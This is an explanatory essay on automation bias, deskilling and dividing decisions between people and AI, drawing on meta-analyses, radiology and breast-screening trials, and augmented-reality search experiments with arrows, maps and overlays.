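The accountants' manager was glad that the team understood the work again, but he thought profit margins in accounting were so thin that the future lay in more automation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also doubted the value of keeping up a skill the industry was moving away from. In their later paper, they point out that hardly anyone regrets losing the skills automatic gearboxes made unnecessary. They see a problem when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand. Accountants, for example, can face legal penalties for a false tax report.

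This reply depends on the tool remaining available, which its user may not control. Managers at the Finnish company removed a program that worked well. The reply also depends on the tool being right. If nobody can do the task unaided, nobody can correct the tool's mistakes, and an employer that keeps people to check the tool's advice is paying for a check that doesn't work. Skill is most clearly dispensable when the tool is always available and either rarely fails or fails in ways that anyone can see.

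Critics also object to treating every accepted error as carelessness. Bainbridge's own argument supports them, because if the computer decides better than the person, even a careful person will often be unable to tell when it is wrong. A high rate of accepted errors doesn't establish complacency unless the experimenter also shows that people looked at the evidence less than they would have without the aid, or less than the task required.

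Even someone who hardly looks may be behaving sensibly. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the cost of acting on it and c is the cost of checking. Take a hypothetical mechanic who needs 30 seconds to check an arrow and an hour to undo a mistake. Even if a check always reveals the error, it pays only when more than one arrow in 120 is wrong. If one in 1,000 is wrong, checking every arrow takes more than eight hours per 1,000 and saves one. But if a mistake costs 100 hours, the mechanic should check every time.

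People rarely know how often an assistant is wrong. They estimate it from the errors they have noticed, and someone who doesn't check will notice few. The person checking may also not be the one harmed by a mistake, so a habit that saves a busy doctor time can be bad for the patient. People may therefore be complacent, but researchers should judge this by comparing how often people check with how often checking would be worthwhile, rather than with perfect vigilance.

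### What the argument predicts for AR and AI advice

Warden and colleagues worked out what the lumberjack hypothesis implies for a headset that helps people find things. A person searching for one object among n similar ones inspects half of them on average. The search takes a + nT/2 seconds, where T is the time to inspect one object and a is the time to confirm the choice and respond. If the headset shows an arrow that correctly points to the object, the person inspects only that object and the time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, an aid of this kind cut searches from ten seconds to five, of which a accounted for 4.6 seconds and T for 0.29.

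The arrow saves time because the wearer no longer looks at the other objects, but if the arrow is wrong, the right object is among them. Nearly all the remaining time is spent confirming and responding, so to go even faster, the wearer has to spend less time confirming. A map takes more effort to use, and a wearer shown a picture of the target still has to search for it. Warden and colleagues therefore predicted that all three cues would produce some automation bias and that the arrow would produce the most, as an earlier experiment with soldiers had suggested.

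In the formula for team accuracy, a more direct cue should raise both a, the acceptance of right advice, and b, the acceptance of wrong advice. An overlay that raised a and left b unchanged would count against the hypothesis. On the attentional account, wearers should also miss more of what the display doesn't mark, especially when they are busy, and check less after a long run of correct advice. Experience in the job should not be enough to prevent this.

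The prediction about skill needs a different test, in which researchers take the assistance away and compare people's performance with their own earlier performance or with that of people who never had it. If the prediction is right, experienced workers will have become worse at the parts of the job that the system did for them, and beginners will have learned those parts less well. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports early signs of the first effect among endoscopists and the second among programmers. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that generative AI, unlike earlier tools, automates thinking and interpretation, which would put a much wider range of skills at risk than just tax calculations.

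Bainbridge's doubt about effortless displays conflicts with Tang's expectation that AR would help people remember. To test this, researchers would have to train one group with overlays and another with a manual, then ask both to do the job without either aid.

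## The view that people and machines should divide decisions between them

Some researchers argue that if a machine is better at some cases and a person at others, each should decide the cases they are better at. They think it is often a mistake for the machine to advise on every case and a person to make every decision, which is the arrangement supporters and critics of assistance usually have in mind.

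Suppose an AI inspects 1,000 castings for cracks. It is confident about 700 of them and right on 99 per cent of those. It is unsure about the other 300 and right on 60 per cent. A human inspector is right on 80 per cent of both groups. The AI alone would get 873 castings right and the inspector alone 800. If the AI decides the 700 and the inspector decides the 300, together they get 933 right. They achieve this synergy without the inspector reviewing any advice from the AI.

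Some of the most open arguments for dividing decisions come from radiology. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) describes an editorial in which the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician-scientist Eric Topol call for clearly separate roles. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* outlines one version, in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists who read scans with AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes dismiss its correct findings. Dividing the work prevents both mistakes on scans where the radiologist never sees the AI's opinion.

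### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the main evidence against having a person review everything. It covers experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. Out of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

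The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues put them on one scale with a statistic called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores vary. The full calculation of g also corrects for a bias that inflates the raw figure. If people with AI average 76 per cent, the AI alone scores 80 per cent and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

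On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). An employer who cared only about the measured result would therefore have done better to use the better one alone. The benefit over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies reporting it. They found no such signs for the other comparison.

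The results varied widely, and two features of the experiments explained part of the variation.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | g, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
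| People better than AI alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |

In a deciding task, people chose among options or gave a number. In a creating task, they produced something open-ended, such as a piece of text. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, although the gain on creating tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI. For example, a person may supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in routine detail. In most of the deciding tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose.

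One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that someone who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

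Some arithmetic makes the hotel result less surprising. A review is either fake or genuine, so when the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48 reviews in every 100, and the AI would be right on 33 of those. The person gains by overriding the AI only if they can pick out enough of the other 15. Someone who judges reviews little better than chance is unlikely to manage this.

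In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis provides strong evidence about that arrangement but little about the alternatives. Only three of the experiments fixed a division of labour in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the AI then made the assessment. With the feedback, the AI was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 87 per cent without it and 75 per cent for the therapists. In another, an AI classified the images on which it estimated that its confidence would be higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they scored 84 per cent, compared with 75 for the AI and 67 for people. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone. Three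 experiments are too few for a firm conclusion, and their pooled result (g = 0.22) could easily have arisen by chance.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

The poor results may also reflect how little experience the participants had. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026) and found that the typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people have no direct way to learn which of the AI's answers to doubt.

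The average effect size (g) was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither average was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Those experiments showed a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and a gain of about the same size with it, but the gain is based on only 24 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

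None of the experiments compared similar people with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. If Berger and colleagues are right, though, some of the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found came from inexperience and would shrink with practice. How much practice helps would depend on how soon people in a given job learn of their mistakes. A mechanic who follows an arrow to the wrong bolt may find out the same afternoon, while a radiologist who dismisses a shadow on an X-ray may find out years later or never. This makes dividing the cases between people and machines more attractive in radiology than in the workshop.

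### How radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists, about 60 per cent of whom had already used AI tools in their work, so inexperience with the task can't explain its results.

The radiologists examined chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the AI's probability estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. That opinion is a reasonable standard but not proof of what the patients had, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

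Measured against the specialists' opinion, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved towards the AI's but on average came no closer to the specialists' opinion. This average combined better estimates when the AI gave a confident prediction that an abnormality was absent with worse ones when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion.

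To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. The comparison uses the odds that an abnormality is present:

log(final odds) = v × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + w × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its output would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. For a perfect reasoner, v and w are both 1. The model best matched the radiologists when v was 0.26 and w was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. For example, a radiologist who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the abnormality is present, and then sees AI evidence with a strength of nine, should raise that estimate to 90 per cent. With v at 0.26, they raise it to 64 per cent.

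Underweighting the AI's estimate wastes information, but on its own it would still leave the radiologist better off with the AI than without it. The harm came from a second mistake, counting the same information twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30 per cent, and the AI, analysing the same shadow, also gives 30 per cent. If the AI has detected nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent will take it as further evidence of disease, because it is well above the usual ten per cent. Giving the AI full weight would then raise the radiologist's estimate to about 62 per cent.

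With a weight of 0.26, the estimate rises only to about 38 per cent, so in a case like this underweighting reduces the error from double counting. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that double counting would push the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings. In the experiment, seeing the AI's probabilities made those readings less accurate.

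The researchers then worked out who should read which X-rays, given the cost of a radiologist's time. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's output, and few to a radiologist who did. For one abnormality, a cloudy area in the lung, radiologists took part in about half the cases if missing it was costly enough. If a miss cost less than about $100, the AI decided nearly everything, because each human reading cost around $10.

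This policy was calculated from the experiment's data, and nobody tested it on patients. It also depends on radiologists continuing to combine evidence badly. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people could learn to combine it better, or that developers could train AI to focus on information the person isn't already using. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a slightly less accurate AI of this kind can sometimes help the team more than the most accurate one.

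### A test of dividing the cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a divided arrangement on the simpler task of judging whether factual statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each statement a probability x of being true. The researchers first measured V(x), how often people judged a statement correctly after seeing x. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following them gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone wherever this probability is higher than V(x).

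People did worse than the AI whenever it was confident because they gave its answers too little weight, mainly out of overconfidence in their own judgement. In theory, the best design let the AI judge the statements it was sure about and sent people the rest, along with its probability estimates.

A second experiment compared this design with four alternatives. It performed best, as predicted, and was significantly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Hiding the AI's probability on the statements sent to people made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. When nothing was automated and people had to make every decision, however, they did significantly better if they saw the AI's probabilities.

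### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest real-world trial of dividing work with AI took place in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In European screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Each low-risk mammogram was then read by one radiologist, and each high-risk one by two. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

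Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on detection and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results, on interval cancers, that January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers here are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

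| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

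The arrangement removed the second reader from most mammograms, and radiologists did 44 per cent less reading. Screening still found 29 per cent more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms.

The result on interval cancers is less certain than some coverage suggests. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which it narrowly did. It shows that screening with AI was not substantially worse on this measure, but doesn't establish whether it was better.

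Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and about half of the increase in non-invasive ones was in the high-grade type, which is evidence against treating them as trivial. Following the women through further rounds of screening should make the benefit of finding these cancers clearer.

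MASAI supports a moderate form of dividing decisions between people and machines. The AI determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but it never cleared a woman on its own. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, and it can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of highlighting suspicious areas. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all the results come from one AI system and one type of scanner in one country.

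### What changes as AI improves

The experiments in the meta-analysis are at least three years old and used much weaker AI than today's. The average result improved from a g of −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, although the 2023 figure could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing for synergy. But the formula for team accuracy implies that stronger AI also makes synergy harder to achieve.

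On a question with two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice automatically gives the right answer. A person who reviews every piece of advice then improves on the AI only if

rate of rejecting wrong advice ÷ rate of rejecting right advice > r ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the AI's accuracy. With the 73 per cent accurate AI from the hotel experiment, the person must be 2.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. With an AI that is 95 per cent accurate, they must be 19 times as likely, and at 99 per cent, 99 times.

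Dividing the cases lowers the ratio required, because the person sees only the cases on which the AI is weak. On the 300 castings where the AI was right 60 per cent of the time, even an inspector who saw its answers would need a ratio of only 1.5. As AI improves, though, fewer such cases remain. In the 2026 version of the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design still sent a substantial share of statements to people, but it was only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they had to the old one's. If the estimate is right, dividing decisions lost nearly all its value between 2024 and 2026, at least for checking statements against known facts.

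Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, argues that better AI also makes human review more expensive, because workers have less reason to check output that is nearly always right and an employer has to pay them more to get the same care.

### Reasons to keep a person

Some of the AI's mistakes matter far more than others. In the castings example, the AI is wrong on seven of the 700 parts it is confident about, and nobody rechecks those parts. Seven unrelated misses might be acceptable, but if all seven came from a new alloy missing from the AI's training data, the factory could be about to ship a whole batch of cracked parts. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and bail decisions, where involving people who do worse on average can be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

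Sending people only the uncertain cases doesn't solve this problem, because the AI can give a wrong answer with high confidence. The calculations behind the divided arrangements depend on the AI's probabilities being accurate. Probabilities that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong for an unusual kind of case, particularly a new one. A person who checked a random sample of the cases the AI decides alone would catch some of these failures, with much less work than reviewing every case.

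A second AI is not always a good substitute for that person. Two systems trained on similar images may miss the same things, and if every hospital buys the same system, they will all make the same mistakes. People can also share a blind spot with the AI, especially if they look at the same image. They are most useful as a check when they have information the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment, clinical history was one source of such information. Among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists working without the AI gave higher estimates when the specialists considered the abnormality present. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI's output did not contain, although they combined the two badly.

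Another reason to involve a person is that someone has to be accountable for the decision. People may want a human to have the final say regardless of accuracy, and the law sometimes requires it. But making someone accountable does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. A radiologist who has to sign off thousands of scans without time to look at them takes the blame for the AI's errors but prevents few of them.

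AR complicates the division because the wearer does the physical work even when the AI makes the decision. For example, a headset could show a mechanic an arrow only when the system is very likely to be right, and otherwise leave the mechanic to work out the next step. The mechanic would then need to know that a missing arrow means "decide for yourself", not "nothing to do here". This would work best if the mechanic followed most arrows without checking them, which is safe only if the system is as reliable as its confidence suggests.

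## Whether advice placed in the wearer's view is checked less

A headset that shows arrows only when the system is confident will still show some wrong ones, and how much harm these do depends partly on whether the wearer checks them. According to the lumberjack trade-off, the easier a cue is to follow, the more often people should follow it when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues expected the opposite, because an overlay spares the wearer from reading a map and should leave more attention for judging the advice.

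### A search among 48 objects

Warden and colleagues compared three cues that differ in how directly they lead the wearer to an object. They analysed the results of 56 psychology students. Each student sat facing 48 objects spread over a half-circle on the floor, a table and a shelf. Every object was made of five coloured toy bricks, and many looked alike. Before each search, a HoloLens 2 headset showed the student a picture of the target for five seconds. The student then looked for the target, fixed their gaze on it and pressed a button.

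In some trials, a green arrow pointed towards the target whichever way the student turned their head, and became a circle once they were looking at it. In others, the headset showed a small overhead map of the room with the target marked, or kept the picture of the target on display. The arrow was fixed to the world, while the map and the picture were fixed to the display. Other trials had no cue.

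The cues were always right for half of the students. For the other 28, they were wrong in two of the twelve trials with each cue (17 per cent). In those trials, the room did not contain the target but did contain a lookalike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The arrow and the map both indicated this lookalike. The right answer was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not here". Warden and colleagues warned these students that the cues might be wrong, but never told them whether their answers were right.

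### How long each search should take

Warden and colleagues extended their search-time model to cover the map and the picture. As before, n is the number of objects, T is the time to inspect one, and a is the time to confirm the choice and respond.

| Cue | Predicted search time | What the wearer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | a + nT/2 | Inspect half the objects on average |
| Arrow | a + T | Inspect one object |
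| Map | a + T + m | Turn the map into a direction (m), then inspect one object |
| Picture | a′ + (n − x)T/2 | Skip x objects that are obviously wrong, inspect half the rest and compare the choice with the picture |

The confirmation time for the picture is a′ instead of a because the wearer can compare the object with the picture feature by feature, which may take longer than comparing it with a memory.

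Subtracting the arrow's time from the unaided time leaves (n/2 − 1)T, or 23T for 48 objects. Students found the target about ten seconds faster with the arrow than with no cue, so T is a little over 0.4 seconds, close to Warden and colleagues' estimate. The map also saved time, though less than the arrow. Searches with the picture took about 15 seconds longer than searches with the arrow, and were also slower than searches with no cue. Students with the picture may have inspected each object more carefully, taken longer to confirm their choice, or both. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

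The same model gives how long it takes to reject a wrong arrow. Warden (2024) points out in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* that a person can be sure a target is absent only after inspecting every object, which takes a + nT. With 48 objects and a T of 0.4 seconds, the inspections alone take about 19 seconds, while looking at only the object under the arrow takes less than half a second.

### What students did with wrong cues

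The arrow was the best cue when it was correct but much worse than the picture when it was wrong. With no cue, students were right 65 per cent of the time.

| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong | Time to a wrong answer after a wrong cue | Time to a right answer after a wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 11 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Picture | 80% | 43% | 38 seconds | 52 seconds |

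The 43 per cent figure is uncertain, because Warden and colleagues also write that students with the picture correctly chose the blue block in 57 per cent of these trials. The blue block was the only correct answer, so the two figures can't both be right. Their earlier preprint contains the same contradiction. The lower figure is more likely to be correct, and the 57 per cent is probably the share of wrong answers, mislabelled as right ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they give an error rate of about 60 per cent for the picture. They also report that students rejected wrong cues in 23 per cent of trials overall, which is the average of 13, 13 and 43 if accuracy with the map was the same as with the arrow.

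The response times are the best evidence that students were not checking carefully. Those who chose the wrong object after a wrong arrow took about 11 seconds, which Warden and colleagues note is similar to the times with perfectly reliable cues. Students who rejected a wrong arrow took nearly four times as long, but they may have spent much of the extra time searching the rest of the room for a target that wasn't there, rather than checking the cued object.

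By the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, students also had little reason to go to this trouble, because it took a lot of effort and was unlikely to reveal an error. Most cues were right, and a full search was slow. By the time students reached the lookalike, they were comparing it with a picture they had seen for only five seconds, so even those who looked closely might have missed the difference.

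### Why the picture did better

The comparison between the arrow and the picture is less fair than the table suggests. In the "wrong" trials the picture still showed the true target and stayed in view, so students had evidence that the lookalike was not the target. A student with the picture who chose the lookalike had therefore made a matching error, while a student who followed the arrow had accepted false advice about where the target was. The picture's 43 per cent measures how well people can spot a near-match with the evidence in front of them, not how willing they are to override a picture that is wrong.

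The map is a better comparison for the arrow, since both gave the same false location and neither kept the target's picture in view. Students were almost equally accurate after a wrong cue from either one, which suggests that fixing the arrow to the world did not make them check it less. Students misled by the map answered in about 15 seconds, compared with 38 for those who rejected it. It also made no difference whether a cue appeared in the centre of the display or about 13 degrees lower.

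Warden and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to follow the most intuitive cue, the AR arrow, without examining the object. Their results support a somewhat different conclusion, that people check less when a cue gives them a location but leaves them to remember what they were looking for. All the cues appeared in the headset, so the experiment could not show whether people would have checked the same advice more on paper or a tablet.

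In Warden's later experiments, which used a wide desktop display, an AR headset and virtual reality, people also followed wrong cues across these displays, so this behaviour isn't limited to headsets. The problem was slightly worse when two cues indicated a location at once, such as an arrow for the general direction and another cue for the exact spot. The second cue makes the advice easier to follow but gives the wearer no new evidence about whether it is right.

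A follow-up, *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025), made the cueing errors easier to see. Its wrong cues pointed to an empty spot in a landscape while the real target was elsewhere in the scene. People still made more errors when the cues were wrong, and the increase was about the same with one cue as with two.

### How reliable an arrow needs to be

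An employer choosing between the arrow and the picture would want to know how often the system is wrong. Warden and colleagues did not calculate a break-even point, but a rough one follows from their accuracy figures. If the cue is right with probability r, and people respond to right and wrong cues as they did in the experiment, then

average accuracy with the arrow = 0.89r + 0.13(1 − r)

average accuracy with the picture = 0.80r + 0.43(1 − r)

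The arrow is 9 points more accurate than the picture when the cue is right and 30 points less accurate when it is wrong. If r is the proportion of cues that are right, the two have the same average accuracy when 0.09r = 0.30(1 − r), so the arrow is more accurate on average only if r is above about 77 per cent. If the picture's true accuracy with a wrong cue is 57 per cent instead of 43, the break-even point rises to 83 per cent. That is almost exactly the reliability in the experiment, so the two cues would have had about the same average accuracy.

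Using the lower figure, average accuracy in the experiment was about 76 per cent with the arrow and 74 per cent with the picture. Following every arrow would have given the right answer 83 per cent of the time. In every 100 trials, students with the arrow lost about nine right answers by rejecting it when it was correct and gained only two by rejecting it when it was wrong. They did better than the 65 per cent they would have scored alone but worse than the arrow, so the result was augmentation without synergy. By the same arithmetic, an arrow that was right less than about 68 per cent of the time would have left them worse off than no cue.

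These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. Suppose accepting a wrong cue does ten times as much harm as missing a target the cue had correctly marked, because the mechanic damages a part instead of just losing time. The break-even equation becomes 0.09r = 3.0(1 − r), and the arrow has to be right about 97 per cent of the time to be the better choice.

The percentages are imprecise. Each figure for wrong cues comes from 56 trials, two for each of 28 students, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low. People would probably also behave differently if the system were more or less reliable. If they checked less as reliability rose, their accuracy with the arrow after a wrong cue could fall below 13 per cent, although wrong cues would be rarer. The calculation also ignores speed, where the arrow has a large advantage.

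### Errors from a real recognition system

Warden and colleagues planted the errors in their cues, using a "Wizard of Oz" method in which a person behind the scenes plays the part of the machine. A working recognition system could fail on different objects, and its arrow could move to the correct object as new camera images came in.

*Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues, 2024) repeated the search with a working system. Raikwar's doctoral dissertation, *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (2024), describes it in detail. The researchers attached a small camera to the front of a headset and used it with the image-recognition model YOLOv5. They had trained the model only on computer-generated pictures of 43 brick objects, not photographs of the real ones. If the model first placed the target in the wrong spot, it could correct the error once the wearer turned towards the right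 spot.

Each of the 53 participants searched for 40 objects with an arrow and the same 40 without one. The arrow was always right for 28 participants, while for the other 25 it came from the recognition model, which was right 88.9 per cent of the time on average.

| Group | Accuracy without arrow | Accuracy with arrow | Time without arrow | Time with arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow always right | 88.5% | 98.8% | 9.2 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
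| Arrow from recognition model | 89.6% | 90.7% | 9.7 seconds | 8.3 seconds |

When one arrow in nine was wrong, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The perfect arrow raised accuracy by ten points and more than halved search time. The imperfect one made people slightly faster, and its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The students in Warden and colleagues' experiment gained from an arrow that was wrong more often, but without help they were right only 65 per cent of the time. Raikwar's participants already found about nine objects in ten without help, so an arrow that was right about as often could add little.

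When the arrow was wrong, accuracy fell to 33.1 per cent, and participants followed 88 of the 112 wrong arrows. These figures don't match exactly, perhaps because the first is an average across participants. Raikwar reports 88.3 per cent accuracy after a correct arrow, but if overall accuracy was 90.7 per cent, that figure can't be right and would have to be about 98 per cent.

Compared with what people could do unaided, a wrong arrow lowered accuracy by about 52 points in Warden and colleagues' experiment and by about 56 in Raikwar's, which used a real system. These results are very similar, which is a good reason to take experiments with planted errors seriously. Raikwar describes the automation bias as worse with the real system, but the raw accuracy figures do not support this, since people were right more often after a wrong arrow (33 per cent compared with 13). The drop from unaided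 accuracy is a fairer comparison because Raikwar's search was easier and the target was always present.

Participants took 16.3 seconds on average when the arrow was wrong and 7.3 when it was right, so they did not follow every wrong arrow at once. Raikwar interprets this to mean that people often suspected an error, looked for the real target, failed to find it and then went back to the object under the arrow. If so, some people who accepted the wrong object had checked first and found nothing better to choose, and not every such case was unthinking obedience.

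### Choosing a coffee machine through the walls

The searches in these experiments had a single right answer that people could in principle recognise on sight. Liu and colleagues instead used a task in which the wearer had to weigh up evidence. They took 32 people aged 18 to 28 around a two-storey university building wearing Apple Vision Pro headsets. At each stop, participants had 20 seconds to decide which of four imaginary coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest, allowing one second for each metre of walking and 15 seconds for each person in the queue. A machine 60 metres away with nobody waiting would take 60 seconds, which is faster than the 70 seconds for one 40 metres away with two people waiting.

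With the overlay, participants could see through the walls and floors to each machine in its actual place, with life-sized figures queuing for it. The map showed the same information on a flat plan. In half of the trials with each display, an AI suggestion marked one machine. Liu and colleagues describe the advice as 75 per cent accurate, but that figure includes half a point for each suggestion of a middling machine. They scored participants' choices in the same way.

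| Measure | Overlay | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy without AI | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Median accuracy with AI | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Cases of over-reliance per eight trials | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Cases of under-reliance per eight trials | 1.63 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues had predicted that people would rely on the AI more appropriately with the overlay, but found the opposite. Three of the eight suggestions were not the best option, and people accepted about 47 per cent of these with the overlay and 24 per cent with the map. People using the overlay did better than without AI when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. With the map, neither difference was statistically significant.

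People were equally confident in their choices with both displays, even though they did worse with the overlay. Workers who try a new AR headset and report feeling sure of their decisions may therefore be making worse ones, which matters for training and procurement.

The overlay's one clear advantage was in locating the machine. After choosing, participants had to point to where it really was, and their median error rate was zero with the overlay and 8 per cent with the map. A technician who already knows which valve to close may therefore be better off with an overlay, even if a map is better for working out which valve it should be.

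### More trusting or less able to check

Over-reliance and under-reliance were both roughly twice as common with the overlay as with the map. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem with the overlay was mainly over-reliance. They base this partly on a comparison with random guessing, which would produce 0.75 cases of over-reliance and 4.25 of under-reliance in eight trials. Overlay users were above the first figure and well below the second. The map is a more useful standard than random guessing, because anyone who gives some weight to advice will accept more of it than a random guesser, whether it is right or wrong.

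Overlay users accepted more wrong advice than map users, but they also rejected more right advice. This suggests they were worse at telling good advice from bad, since greater trust alone would have led them to accept more of both. If nearly all the under-reliance consisted of turning down the best machine, people accepted right advice about 67 per cent of the time with the overlay and 83 per cent with the map. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Liu and colleagues also counted as under-reliance cases in which someone rejected a middling machine and picked the worst.

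The overlay made the underlying decision harder even without AI. When participants had no advice, median accuracy was 0.66 with the overlay and 0.88 with the map. Judging the AI's suggestion requires making much the same decision, so the overlay made that harder too. Participants told the interviewers that the queuing figures overlapped, which made them hard to count. A machine behind a wall could look close when the route to it was long. More people also ran out of time with the overlay. Of 256 trials with AI advice on each display, Liu and colleagues had to drop 19 for the overlay and eight for the map.

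The task's layout may have added to the difficulty. In every trial, Liu and colleagues placed the four machines at the same straight-line distance from the participant, so participants could learn almost nothing about which machine was nearest on foot by looking through the walls, whereas the plan showed the corridors. An overlay that drew the walking routes, or put a number above each queue, might have worked much better. The experiment is good evidence about this kind of X-ray view but weaker evidence about overlays in general.

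It was also reasonable for overlay users to rely on the AI. They scored 0.66 alone and 0.70 with its help, but its suggestions scored 0.75, so they would have done better by accepting every one. Map users scored 0.88 alone and would have done worse by accepting every suggestion. Nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was, but they could presumably tell when they were struggling. Some of the recorded over-reliance must also be coincidence.

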